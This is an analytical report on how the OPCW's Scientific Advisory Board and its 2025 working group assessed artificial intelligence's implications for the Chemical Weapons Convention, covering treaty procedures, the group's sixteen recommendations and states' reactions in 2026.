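# Expert advice under treaties on AI and dual-use science: the case for and against

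## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its scientific advisers

Artificial intelligence (AI) helps chemists to design useful substances and work out how to make them, and the same help could serve someone who wants a chemical weapon. A company that builds AI models can judge for itself whether AI makes such weapons easier to obtain, and a government can judge for its own country. Almost every state already receives advice from the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a group of experts. The OPCW, based in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997 and lets international inspectors check whether its members comply.

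### A ban that turns on purpose

Chemistry is hard to police because the harmful substances and the useful ones are often the same. Factories use phosgene to make foams, coatings, plastics and pharmaceuticals, according to OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a visual guide for diplomats. But phosgene is also a choking agent, which injures the lungs until they fill with fluid, and OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* lists it as one alongside chlorine. A substance, technology or piece of research is called dual-use if it has peaceful uses but could also be used for weapons. A treaty that outlawed phosgene would shut down a good deal of ordinary industry, but one that outlawed only filled shells would let a state keep tonnes of the gas next door to a factory making empty ones.

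The CWC covers new chemicals through the general purpose criterion in Article II. Under this rule, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder has it for a purpose that the treaty permits, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The treaty lists the permitted purposes but not the forbidden ones. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, regardless of where it comes from or how it is made. A new molecule proposed by a computer therefore falls under the ban once someone sets out to make it as a weapon.

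The law needs no update for AI on this point. But the criterion is only a legal test, so the treaty's members need scientists to tell them whether AI is in fact putting such molecules within reach of more people.

### Schedules, declarations and inspections

Inspectors cannot track every toxic chemical in commerce, so the treaty includes three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check. The schedules are only for verification. OPCW staff point out in their guide that Article II, not the schedules, defines chemical weapons.

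Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have a history as weapons, or a high potential to become weapons, and have little or no peaceful use. It includes the nerve agents sarin and VX, the mustard agents, and two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Toxins are poisons produced by living organisms, and they also fall under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals, such as phosgene, that have been used as weapons or could be, and that industry may produce in large quantities. Each schedule covers both toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them. Some entries name a single substance and others a whole family of related structures, so it can take a chemist to determine whether a given compound is listed.

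Every year, each state declares what its relevant facilities have done and what they expect to do. The declarations described in OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) covered past activities, planned production for 2026 at Schedule 1 facilities, and expected activity for 2026 at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants. Verification also extends to plants that make certain unscheduled organic chemicals, according to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty.

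The other half of the inspectors' work concerns weapons from the past. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) reports the OPCW's own count of 3,518 chemical weapons inspections up to the end of August 2025. Thirteen states had destroyed 74 of the factories that once made such weapons, and five states had converted another 23 to peaceful use. This work has shrunk now that states have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. The then Director-General wrote in OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) that the organisation had turned towards preventing the re-emergence of chemical weapons. Prevention depends much more than destruction did on judging which new technologies matter, so scientific advice now carries more weight.

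### Three organs and a Director-General

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* divides the OPCW's work among three organs, with different powers.

The principal organ is the Conference of the States Parties, the countries bound by the treaty. TASS, the Russian news agency, put their number at 193 in a report on the Conference's November 2026 session. The Conference meets every year, and each member has one vote. It adopts the budget, elects the Council, appoints the Director-General and reviews compliance. Members first seek consensus on matters of substance. If they fail, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries again. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can normally decide, so a single objector can delay a decision but not block it. About every five years the members hold a special session, the Review Conference, to examine how the treaty is working,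 and the treaty requires them to take scientific and technological developments into account. The next is due in 2028.

The Executive Council governs between those meetings. It has 41 member states, which the Conference elects by region for two-year terms. The treaty reserves 16 of the seats, as a rule, for the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, so the countries with the most to inspect have a strong influence over how inspections work. Decisions of substance need two-thirds of the whole Council, or 28 votes. The Council considers doubts about whether a state is complying, asks that state to correct the problem, and in cases of particular gravity and urgency brings the matter directly to the United Nations General Assembly and the Security Council.

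The Technical Secretariat consists of inspectors, scientists and administrators. They carry out verification and report to the Council any doubts about compliance that they cannot resolve with the state concerned. They may not take instructions from any government. The Conference appoints the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once. The current Director-General is Sabrina Dallafior Matter, a Swiss diplomat, whose term runs from 25 July 2026 to 24 July 2030 (OPCW, 2025). Her predecessor, Fernando Arias, made the 2024 and 2025 decisions on scientific advice.

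### The Scientific Advisory Board

The treaty itself requires the SAB, so the board's existence does not depend on the goodwill of whoever leads the organisation. Paragraph 21(h) of Article VIII obliges the Conference to review scientific and technological developments that could affect the treaty and, for that purpose, to direct the Director-General to establish a board of independent experts. Paragraph 45 makes the Director-General responsible for running it.

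The negotiators left most other details about the Board undecided. Its terms of reference were still on a list of unresolved issues when the treaty came into force in April 1997, according to the Conference's later decision, OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004). A facilitator then held informal consultations among the members. The first Director-General helped to develop the text, according to The Trench's history of science review in the treaty, *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*. The Conference adopted the terms in December 1997 and amended them in 2004.

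Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the Board has 25 members. Governments nominate candidates, and the Director-General appoints members from these after consulting the States Parties. The terms call for a comprehensive spread of scientific fields and a fair distribution among the regions, so the Director-General has to weigh expertise against geography. Members must be citizens of one of the 193 States Parties, a rule that excludes very few people. They serve three-year terms, with a limit of two in a row, and elect their chair each year.

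Members of the Scientific Advisory Board serve in their individual capacity and speak for themselves as scientists, not for the governments that nominated them. They may still work for a government, and the terms of reference expressly allow members from defence and military organisations as well as from universities and chemical companies. The January 2023 membership list on the Board's web page, OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board*, includes scientists from the defence research establishments of Britain, France, India, Sweden and the United States. Their presence is unsurprising, because much of the world's knowledge of nerve agents is in such establishments. The list also includes Bartosz Grzybowski, a chemist who builds software for planning how to synthesise molecules, so the Board had some direct knowledge of AI in chemistry before it made AI a priority.

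Several rules protect the members' independence. They must disclose any activity that could affect their impartiality or the appearance of it, and they declare each year who paid for their attendance at extra meetings. According to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024), the chair at the time, Günter Povoden, described the Board's advice in May 2024 as "objective, impartial, and free from political influence". He was describing his own board, so his statement is not independent evidence of its impartiality.

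Other rules tie the Board closely to the Director-General. The chair draws up the agenda in consultation with the Director-General, who may add any item within the terms of reference. Observers need the Director-General's written approval to attend. The Board deliberates in closed session, and its members sign secrecy agreements and may address governments formally only through the Secretariat. The Director-General can also dismiss a member for just cause, such as a breach of confidentiality, but must give written reasons. The Board has far less freedom to publish than a national academy of sciences, which can choose what to publish and when.

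When a subject needs more time or more specialised people than the Board has, the Director-General can consult the Board and set up a Temporary Working Group (TWG) to address a specific issue by a deadline. (According to the OPCW's web page, the Board itself has this power, but under paragraph 45 of the Chemical Weapons Convention it belongs to the Director-General.) A member of the Board chairs the group. The other members can come from lists that governments submit or from the Board's own suggestions, so the group can include outside experts whom no government has proposed. A group on chemical forensics, the study of what a sample can reveal about a chemical's origin, was given two years, and the group on AI, which started on 1 January 2025, was given one.

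The working group's report goes to the Board, which may comment on it but must attach it unaltered to its own annual report. The Board adopts the annual report by consensus, but if members cannot agree on the conclusions or recommendations, the rules require them to reflect minority views "as appropriate". The annual report then goes to the Director-General, who submits it to the Executive Council with a written response. The Board also prepares a much longer survey of science and technology for each Review Conference. In 2024, its chair briefed the yearly Conference in person.

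These steps can follow one another quickly. The Board met from 27 to 31 May 2024, Arias dated his response 4 July, and the Council had both documents when it opened its session on 9 July. Arias argued in his response that the Board's work matters most to states with limited resources, which cannot easily keep up with the science on their own. This is the main sense in which the Board works on behalf of all 193 members, since many of them lack the chemists that a government with a large defence laboratory can consult.

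### Assessment, recommendation and decision

Much confusion about expert advice comes from treating three different acts as one. To assess a risk is to say how large it is, how it is changing and how good the evidence is. To recommend is to say what someone should do about it. To decide is to commit the organisation or its members to doing it.

The SAB does only the first two. Under its terms of reference, it assesses and reports on developments in science and technology, advises on changes that states propose to the schedules, judges the merit of verification methods when the Director-General asks, and makes recommendations for the Review Conferences. In 2016, for instance, it advised that catalogue numbers alone should not determine whether a chemical falls under a schedule, because such a number is only one way to identify a substance. None of these functions lets the Board change a schedule,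 order an inspection or spend money. The Conference and the Council make such decisions, as does the Director-General within his or her own powers. For example, Director-General Arias accepted the Board's recommendation to set up the working group on AI.

Advice can win support without leading to a decision. In 2019 states added new entries to Schedule 1, and very little information about those chemicals was openly available. In its report to the 2023 Review Conference, the Board proposed a workshop to pool what was known, and it repeated the proposal in May 2024. Arias agreed that the OPCW needed the information, above all for the safety of its own staff, and repeated his interest in a workshop or something similar. Nobody had turned the idea down, but in April 2025 OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) listed the workshop again. The Board had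 also suggested in 2024 that the Secretariat hire or borrow specialists in fields such as AI. Arias's note contains no specific reply to that suggestion, and a year later the Board again asked for more staff with expertise in emerging technologies.

The choice of question is a kind of influence that does not fit neatly under any of the three acts. Whoever writes a working group's mandate decides what it will assess and what it will leave out. At the OPCW this is the Director-General, whom states appoint and can decline to reappoint. An assessment can be honest and still miss the point because nobody asked the experts the right question.

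The dispute over AI and chemical weapons is mostly about who should assess the risk. Supporters of treaty-based advice think the SAB and its working groups should assess how AI changes it, on behalf of all 193 States Parties. They want governments to get a common account of the problem from the OPCW before they decide anything. Those who favour other venues think assessment should be done by bodies that can test AI models directly, such as the companies that build them and the AI security institutes that governments have set up to look for dangerous capabilities. The OPCW would then apply their findings to its own work under the treaty.

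## The OPCW's working group on artificial intelligence, 2024 to 2026

The OPCW has used its advisory system to study AI once, through a Temporary Working Group that met during 2025 and published its report in March 2026. Both supporters and critics of expert advice under treaties can cite the case. The group's 15 experts, from 14 countries, agreed on an account of what AI means for the treaty, but they had more to recommend about the OPCW's own use of AI than about how others might use it.

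### From databases to a working group

The Scientific Advisory Board's interest in AI grew out of its attention to data. In its 2012 survey of science for the coming Review Conference, it noted that databases of chemicals, especially biologically active ones, were growing and that people were sharing more data around the world. The working group recounts this early history in its final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Participants discussed AI at a workshop the Board held in Brazil in 2017, and the Board's 2018 survey included a section on big data, informatics and AI, which recommended that they continue to be assessed. A two-day workshop in June 2022 covered uses such as drug discovery and planning chemical syntheses. In its 2023 survey, the Board again asked the OPCW to monitor the field closely and to consider its opportunities as well as its risks.

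The Board took up AI early, but until 2023 its advice was essentially to monitor the subject. On 22 and 23 April 2024, Director-General Fernando Arias brought ten outside experts to the OPCW, two of them members of the Board, to explain what AI could do and how it was likely to develop. AiXist (2025), a non-governmental consortium concerned with AI and existential risks, named IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture as participants, so AI developers were involved before the Board recommended a working group at the end of May. Arias announced his decision to create the group to the Executive Council in July.

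Before the group started work, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference on AI and the treaty in Rabat from 22 to 24 October 2024. It drew 190 participants from governments, international and non-governmental organisations, universities and the chemical industry. They came from 46 States Parties, about a quarter of the membership, and from all five regional groups. According to the OPCW (2025), its early discussions of AI had concentrated on how the technology could benefit its own work, while participants in Rabat also considered the risks. They stressed that the benefits of AI should reach every region and that it could help developing countries meet their treaty obligations. Both points reappeared in the working group's recommendations.

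### Fifteen experts and six subjects

Arias formally established the group in December 2024, and its mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its task was to understand how AI affects the treaty's purpose and to identify risks and opportunities for implementing the treaty.

The terms of reference named six technical subjects. Two concern making chemicals: software that predicts how to synthesise a molecule, and laboratories that are automated or remotely controlled. The other four are the quality and protection of data, the prediction of a chemical's properties and of the spectra used to identify it, the combination of readings from several sensors, and simulation for training. These four relate more to the daily work of an inspectorate, although software that predicts a chemical's properties could also help someone looking for a more toxic one.

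For each subject, the group had to say what AI newly makes possible, what limits it, and which non-scientific factors might speed up or slow its adoption. The mandate also included questions about the treaty, with misuse as one concern among several. Arias asked which warning signs could reveal misuse, which existing safeguards could help prevent it, and how the OPCW could promote responsible use. He also asked which AI tools were mature enough for the OPCW to adopt, how the chemical industry would change, and how AI would affect verification.

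Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a member of the Board, chaired the group, with Hajar Mousannif as vice-chair. Its 15 members came from the Board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. Mousannif and Peter Hotchkiss, the Board's secretary, also listed the armed forces in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, their slides on the report. The members split into four subgroups, led by scientists from Australia, South Korea and South Africa and by Colonel Günter Povoden of Austria, who had chaired the Board in 2024. One subgroup covered both synthesis planning and automated laboratories, so a single team handled a large part of the misuse question.

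After an informal online meeting in January, the full group met three times, for three days each. The first meeting, in April, was in The Hague. The second, from 24 to 26 June, was in Shanghai, at a centre for AI cooperation between China and the other BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). The third, in September, was at the OPCW's laboratory and training centre in the Netherlands. According to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), Müller-Buschbaum could not attend, so Mousannif chaired it. The members also spoke online every two weeks from March to November, and some of them met in December to draft the report. The European Union and the United States paid for the group's activities, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. This shared support has some significance because the three agree on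 little else at the OPCW.

The group heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, ten from its own members and three from OPCW staff who work on verification and inspections. In their acknowledgements, the members called the outside speakers' perspectives "the primary foundation for the recommendations". They also reviewed published research and used AI tools to speed up their own work. Their account of the method includes no tests of AI models for dangerous capabilities. This was expert review, like that done by a national academy of sciences, and the quality of its conclusions depends on the literature and the speakers.

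The whole group then approved each subgroup's findings by consensus. Because the members came from countries with very different interests in chemistry and AI, the text is hard to dismiss as one country's view. However, readers cannot tell which findings everyone accepted from the start and which were agreed only after an argument.

### The sixteen recommendations

The report is dated 3 March 2026 in CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*, about 21 months after the Board asked for a group, and runs to about 120 pages. The group's central finding is that AI is already changing parts of chemistry that matter to the treaty. The members judged that software for planning syntheses can lower technical barriers and save time, for legitimate chemists and for others. They were also concerned about automated laboratories. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and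 machines at the provider's site carry out the experiment. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses what to try next. Both could reduce the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing rather than from written instructions. The group reasoned that if a weapons programme needs fewer skilled people and less local equipment, the traditional signs of one may change too.

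The 16 recommendations fall into five areas. One area, continued monitoring, contains two recommendations. The group advised the OPCW to keep following AI after the mandate ended, through staff assessments, expert meetings, small groups of the Board, or a combination of these. It also recommended formal monitoring of automated laboratories in particular, with regular technical assessments, contact with the leading developers, and exercises to explore how people would use such laboratories in practice.

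Four recommendations concern outreach. The group recommends strengthening ties with other organisations that work on AI safety and ethics, and building partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals so that more developers know the treaty exists. It also wants the Secretariat to keep a current list of vendors of AI software for planning syntheses, with special attention to products that anyone can use without an identity check, and to make those vendors aware of the risks. The fourth recommendation is to draw up a list of indicators that could help national authorities recognise misuse of AI. Members suggested several, including attempts to acquire toxic chemicals without a legitimate context and unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms.

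Some of the listed indicators are difficult for governments to detect. A customs officer or a police force may notice a suspicious purchase of chemicals, but only the company that runs a platform can see what its users type. The group's members also pointed out that some synthesis software is open-source, so a user can install it on a private computer, where no company sees the queries. An indicator based on what users type is useful to a government only if companies look for it and report what they find, and the OPCW cannot oblige them to do either.

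The three recommendations on verification concern the OPCW's own use of AI. The most detailed is for an AI system to process the declarations that states submit each year. It would turn them into machine-readable text, translate them, extract the relevant data and store everything in a searchable database, and human experts would review and approve each record. Under the other two, the Secretariat would look for further uses of AI in verification, such as spotting inconsistencies in declarations, and would evaluate or develop AI models that help instruments detect and identify chemicals.

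Organisational readiness and training is the largest area, with five recommendations. The first is to hire data scientists and software engineers. Two more are to train inspectors with virtual and augmented reality exercises and to use AI simulations of chemical plants and accidents for training. A fourth is to provide a secure chatbot, cut off from outside networks, that could draft and summarise documents and help inspectors find technical information quickly.

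In its fifth recommendation in this area, the group suggested that the Secretariat explore AI tools to map the "chemical space" around known warfare agents (the range of related molecules that could exist) and new ways to make the known agents. The aim is to anticipate threats, especially from chemicals outside the treaty's schedules. Of everything in the report, this recommendation comes closest to assessing a future weapons risk directly. It is also the most sensitive, because a good map would be an information hazard, meaning true information that is dangerous to spread. The Secretariat would have to decide who may see the map before creating it.

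The last two recommendations are on capacity building. One is a programme to teach States Parties about current AI, the management of data and the signs of misuse. The other is a "twinning" scheme, in which a country with advanced AI would help one with less. The twinning scheme is the only one of the 16 recommendations that involves work by the States Parties themselves. The rest are tasks for the OPCW, nearly all for the Secretariat.

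### Misuse and the OPCW's own use of AI

Four of the 16 recommendations are mainly about misuse: the monitoring of automated laboratories, the vendor list, the misuse indicators and the mapping of chemical space. Seven are mainly about the OPCW's own use of AI: the three on verification, the two on training, the chatbot and the new staff. The other five, on general monitoring, partnerships and help for member states, apply to both. The findings also focus less on misuse. Sections with misuse in their titles take up about ten of the 74 pages of findings, according to the report's table of contents, although other sections also discuss it.

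The members appear to have taken misuse seriously. They wrote that they had paid "particular attention" to emerging risks, and their recommendation to map unknown nerve agents may matter more than several about software for the office. The terms of reference explain much of the balance of the recommendations, since Arias asked about data quality, sensors and training, and the group advised him on those subjects. Practicality probably explains some of the rest. The OPCW can buy a chatbot or retrain its inspectors on its own authority if it has the money, but it has no authority over the companies whose software might help someone poison people.

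The group made 16 recommendations, but none was for the OPCW to measure how much a general-purpose AI model would help someone obtain a chemical weapon, compared with what that person could already do with textbooks and search engines. Of the gaps in the group's advice, this one matters most for the dispute over venues. The group advised the OPCW to monitor the technology, talk to its makers and teach governments what to look for. An advocate of treaty-based assessment can read this advice as the sensible start of a longer programme, while a critic can read it as evidence that the OPCW's own experts expect the measuring to happen elsewhere.

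### Paragraph 47

In paragraph 47 of the report, the members accepted that the OPCW "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of AI", but argued that effective oversight under the treaty requires more than passive observation.

The first point follows from how the treaty works. It binds states, and each state must enforce the ban at home through national measures. But nothing in the treaty lets the OPCW license an AI model, inspect a software company or order it to withhold a product. The OPCW would need a new decision by its members, and quite possibly an amendment, to gain such powers.

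The second point rests on what the OPCW can offer others. The members called it "uniquely positioned" to help close gaps in governance, for example by contributing to certification standards that aim to prevent the misuse of AI in chemistry. Such a standard might require a company that sells synthesis-planning software to check who its customers are. The OPCW would supply the knowledge of chemical weapons, and another body would write and enforce the standard. The group also wanted the OPCW to join discussions of AI governance where chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks come up, though it added that nobody expects the OPCW to take part in every forum. It also wanted the OPCW to fit its policies to existing international standards where it can.

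Many other forums already deal with AI. The group's members listed a United Nations advisory body, UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and the intergovernmental summits on AI safety that began in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. They also listed the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading AI companies exchange information about risks, including chemical weapons. The claim that the OPCW is in a unique position is strong when it rests on the organisation's near-universal membership and knowledge of chemical weapons, but weaker when it concerns AI. The group itself observed that many of the important advances in AI originate outside chemistry, which makes them hard to follow for an organisation whose core expertise is chemical.

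The recommendations are also weaker than paragraph 47. None of the 16 includes the idea of certification. In the recommendation that follows the paragraph, the members ask the Secretariat only to strengthen its relationships with other organisations, so that the OPCW stays informed and can identify areas that need further attention. This is fairly close to the passive observation that the members had rejected as insufficient.

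### How states received the report

Governments had supported the group while it was at work. In October 2025 the United States ambassador, Shampaine, thanked the Secretariat in *Emerging Technology* for the summary of the Shanghai meeting and praised the guest speakers. At the Conference of the States Parties that November, South Korea said in *Emerging technologies* (2025) that it highly valued the Board's attention to AI, and noted that AI is a tool for peaceful chemistry and verification but also poses risks.

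The Executive Council held the first debate after publication at its 111th session, from 10 to 13 March 2026, about a week after the date on the report. Arias told the Council that the text was already on the website, although the Board had yet to adopt it formally and he had yet to endorse it. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), he justified the early release by saying that states should have the information as a basis for further discussion.

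Eighteen delegations spoke under agenda item 8, on emerging technologies. They included the United States, China, India, Germany, France and Saudi Arabia, as well as Russia, which attended as an observer without a seat on the Council. Iran spoke in other debates that week but not in this one. The Secretariat gave a briefing, and the Council took no decision, according to OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). The report lists the speakers but not what they said. The discussion was calm by the standards of the session. The report records delegations using their right of reply, the usual means of answering another state's criticism, in the general debate and in the debates on Syria, terrorism and the alleged use of chemical weapons, but not on AI.

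The European Union and Germany welcomed the report most warmly. In *Statement of the European Union*, Attas (2026) called the areas covered by the report key to carrying out the treaty effectively and offered continued funding. He asked for an inclusive process that actively involved all States Parties and drew on outside experts and civil society, but this request concerned procedure rather than the report's content. Germany went a little further. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, Korczynski (2026) called the recommendations well balanced and said that his government looked forward to concrete steps by the Secretariat.

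India was more guarded. Its delegation "took note" of the recommendations, which in diplomatic usage acknowledges a document without endorsing it, and called for consultations among States Parties to examine them. India insisted that any AI used in the Secretariat's work must preserve human oversight, institutional accountability, data security and the integrity of verification. It also wanted states to discuss the cost and the possible effect on the Secretariat's structure and priorities. These conditions apply to the recommendations on the OPCW's own use of AI, which had looked the easiest to carry out. India's caution makes sense, because states declare their chemical plants to the OPCW in confidence and will want to know what sort of system will process those declarations. India's statement contains no specific objection to the recommendations on misuse.

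Speaking for China in the general debate, Shen (2026) said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo* that AI brings risks and challenges for chemical arms control, commended the Director-General and the Secretariat for addressing them early, and asked for open and inclusive discussions with broad participation. He also urged certain states to stop restricting the peaceful use of chemical science and technology, an old dispute about access that recurs in OPCW debates. India similarly said that lower technical and resource barriers would let all States Parties benefit equitably from new technology. Emphasizing training and shared benefits is therefore one way to keep the support of countries that suspect arms control is holding them back, and the group's two recommendations on capacity building help do this.

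### What the OPCW has acted on

Several activities the group recommended had begun before it published anything. On 11 March, only eight days after the date on the report, Korczynski welcomed a new post of AI Advisor at the OPCW. The post fits the recommendation to hire people with expertise in AI, but the Board's similar requests in 2024 and 2025 are at least as likely to have prompted it. In 2025 the Secretariat introduced an AI-supported platform that scans scientific publications, patents and news for technological trends. Arias presented it mainly as a way to find and test new equipment, so it covers only part of the monitoring the group had in mind. Work on virtual reality training for inspections was also in progress.

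The OPCW had already launched an AI Research Challenge, a competition for ways to use AI in the organisation's work, and chosen four projects. The group suggested that the projects' results could contribute to its recommendation on detecting and identifying chemicals. In March 2026 the European Union was still waiting for the final report on the challenge.

China and the OPCW held their first AI training workshop for member states in Shanghai in June 2025, separately from the working group's meeting there that month. China (2025) reported nearly 50 participants from 29 countries, four-fifths of them from the global South. In March 2026, Shen reported nearly 40 participants from 28 countries. By either count, about one member state in seven took part. Shen announced that a second workshop would be held in Hangzhou in 2026.

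All this activity relates to the parts of the report on the OPCW's own use of AI, general monitoring and capacity building. None of the work that Arias and these delegations described in March 2026 was on the vendor list, the misuse indicators or the mapping of chemical space. The report was then only days old and had not been formally approved, so this is not evidence of neglect. It does mean that the OPCW had already made progress on the recommendations about its own tools but still had to start most of the work on misuse.

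The Board was to take the next formal step at its fortieth session, scheduled for 5 to 8 May 2026. Arias's endorsement was to follow, less than three months before he handed over to Sabrina Dallafior Matter in July. The longer-term work therefore falls to her as Director-General, although she neither commissioned the report nor chose who wrote it.

Her first Conference of the States Parties opened on 23 November 2026. TASS said the week would include the programme and budget for 2027, elections to the Council and a debate on the peaceful uses of chemistry. Its summary did not mention AI, but it was not a full agenda, and the Conference had discussed emerging technologies under a separate item the year before. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, the United Kingdom said that AI could help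 both legitimate chemists and inspectors, but might also change the kind of chemical threat that states face and how common it is. It named Russia as the gravest danger to the treaty.

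## The case for assessing AI and chemistry through the treaty body

Most people who want the OPCW to assess AI have said so in short speeches that also covered other subjects. Fernando Arias wrote in OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) that the Scientific Advisory Board gives the Director-General, the staff and the States Parties "a solid foundation" for their discussions and decisions. On taking office in July 2026, Sabrina Dallafior stressed that the organisation's tools must keep pace with new technologies, including AI, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. In a statement published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, the United Kingdom told the Conference in November that the OPCW must anticipate the changes AI brings "rather than react to them".

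These remarks, and longer appeals from non-governmental organisations, rest on five arguments. The arguments are largely independent, so someone can accept the legal one, for instance, and still doubt that the OPCW has much to say about AI models.

### The ban already covers new chemicals

The general purpose criterion reaches beyond the schedules, so states do not need to negotiate a new ban before anyone can assess what AI adds to the risk. The advisers can start from a definition that every member has accepted. In a presentation on AI and the criterion, the OPCW concludes that it must be ready for the misuse of industrial chemicals, pesticides, drugs that act on the central nervous system, and bioregulators (substances that control processes in the body). Arias made a similar point in 2025 using the example of chlorine, which is outside the schedules but which attackers have used many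 times.

The argument is sound but limited. The criterion applies to a dangerous molecule no matter who discovers the danger, so the ban would also fully cover one found by a company's safety team. The law's breadth is therefore a good reason not to write a new treaty, but only a weak reason to prefer the OPCW's advisers to other experts.

Designs for chemicals are also harder to inspect than the chemicals themselves. In Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, Onzila Aziz, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies Sindh, points out that people can design molecules on a computer anywhere, without a laboratory and without declaring anything. She overstates the problem by saying that AI could produce chemicals "beyond the scope of the CWC", since they would be outside the treaty's schedules but still banned as weapons. But she is right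 about inspection. A state that used AI to design a weapon would break the treaty's ban on developing one, but inspectors would have no plant to visit and other states would have to prove what the design was for.

### A route from advice to binding change

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the members can change what every member has to declare without amending the treaty itself. They can use a quicker procedure for administrative or technical changes to most of the annexes, and all changes to the lists of chemicals must go through it. A company can publish a warning about a class of chemicals, and a government can regulate its own firms, but neither can change what every member has to declare.

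| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change, with supporting information | Any State Party | None |
| Send the proposal to all members and the Executive Council | Director-General | "Promptly" |
| Evaluate its consequences for the treaty | Director-General | 60 days after receipt |
| Recommend adoption or rejection | Executive Council | 90 days after receipt |
| Object to the recommendation | Any State Party | 90 days after receiving it |
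| Decide the matter if anyone has objected | Conference of the States Parties | Its next session |
| Bring an approved change into force | All States Parties | 180 days after notice of approval, unless the Council recommends or the Conference decides on another period |

Suppose the Board reports that widely available AI tools have made it much easier to find the members of an unlisted family of highly toxic chemicals. Only a State Party can propose a change in response, so at least one government would have to take up the Board's advice.

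Suppose a government sends the Director-General a proposal on 1 March to add the whole family of chemicals to a schedule. The Board then has a second role, because one of its functions is to advise on proposed changes to the schedules. It can tell the Director-General whether the family has peaceful uses, whether the wording would accidentally cover a pesticide or a medicine, and whether laboratories can detect the chemicals. The Director-General has until 30 April to evaluate the proposal. The Council has until 30 May to make its recommendation, so it may have only a month to consider the evaluation.

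If the Council recommends adoption and nobody objects by about 28 August, the proposal is approved and the new entry takes effect in late February, almost exactly a year after it was proposed. States would then have to declare relevant activities with these chemicals, and inspectors could check those activities. Using the chemicals as weapons is already banned.

A single objection sends the proposal to the Conference, which usually meets in late November and can still approve it by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus. The entry would then take effect in late May, about three months later than it would have without the objection. The delay could be much longer if the government submitted its proposal in mid-June, because an objection could then arrive in December, just after the Conference had met. Unless the members held a special session, they would not vote until the following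 November, and the change would take effect nearly two years after the proposal. The right to object also protects the proposer, because if the Council recommends rejection, any state can object and bring the question before the Conference.

States have used this route before, most notably in 2019 to add new nerve agents to Schedule 1. But the procedure is harder to apply to AI than to a single new agent. The OPCW's working group noted that the chemical space around known agents contains thousands of potential analogues, which may be similarly lethal and fall outside current controls. An entry for a whole family could cover many of them at once, but someone with the same software could move on to another family long before the year was up. The schedules are also public, so naming a family to guide inspectors would also show everyone else where to look for lethal analogues.

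The more basic limit is that the schedules list chemicals, not software. If the Board concluded that a particular AI model was the problem, adding chemicals to a schedule would not restrict that model. The treaty has a route from advice to law, and no AI company or national testing institute has anything comparable, but the route works only for advice about substances.

### A finding made for 193 states

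People accept unwelcome findings more readily from a body they helped to create than from a rival or a seller. An AI company has a commercial reason to understate the dangers of its own product, and perhaps to exaggerate those of a competitor's. A government that finds a risk in AI for chemistry may use the finding to justify restrictions on exports, and the countries affected will suspect that this was the aim.

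India, for example, told the Executive Council in March 2026 that "effective and non-discriminatory implementation" of the treaty's provisions on peaceful uses was essential. An Indian official has less reason to distrust a board that has had an Indian scientist on it than an institute that answers to a foreign government. The treaty also requires a scientific advisory board, which no other disarmament treaty does.

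A finding by the Board has no legal force, but supporters claim it can settle opinion on whether the problem exists, so that governments argue only about what to do. According to the Embassy of Qatar in The Hague's *Qatar Stresses Importance of Technology in Preventing Chemical Weapons Use*, Qatar's representative, Al-Mulla, took a similar view in July 2025, calling multilateral cooperation the most effective approach to the challenges of emerging technologies. In the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*, Dallafior likewise described the progress in dealing with the former Syrian regime's chemical weapons as "successful multilateralism in action" and credited political will, technical expertise and international cooperation.

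The reception of the working group's report offers some support for this case. Ukraine (2026) commended the Board and the group for their work on assessing technology, and China also responded favourably. But the report was easy to accept because it blamed no country and named no model as dangerous.

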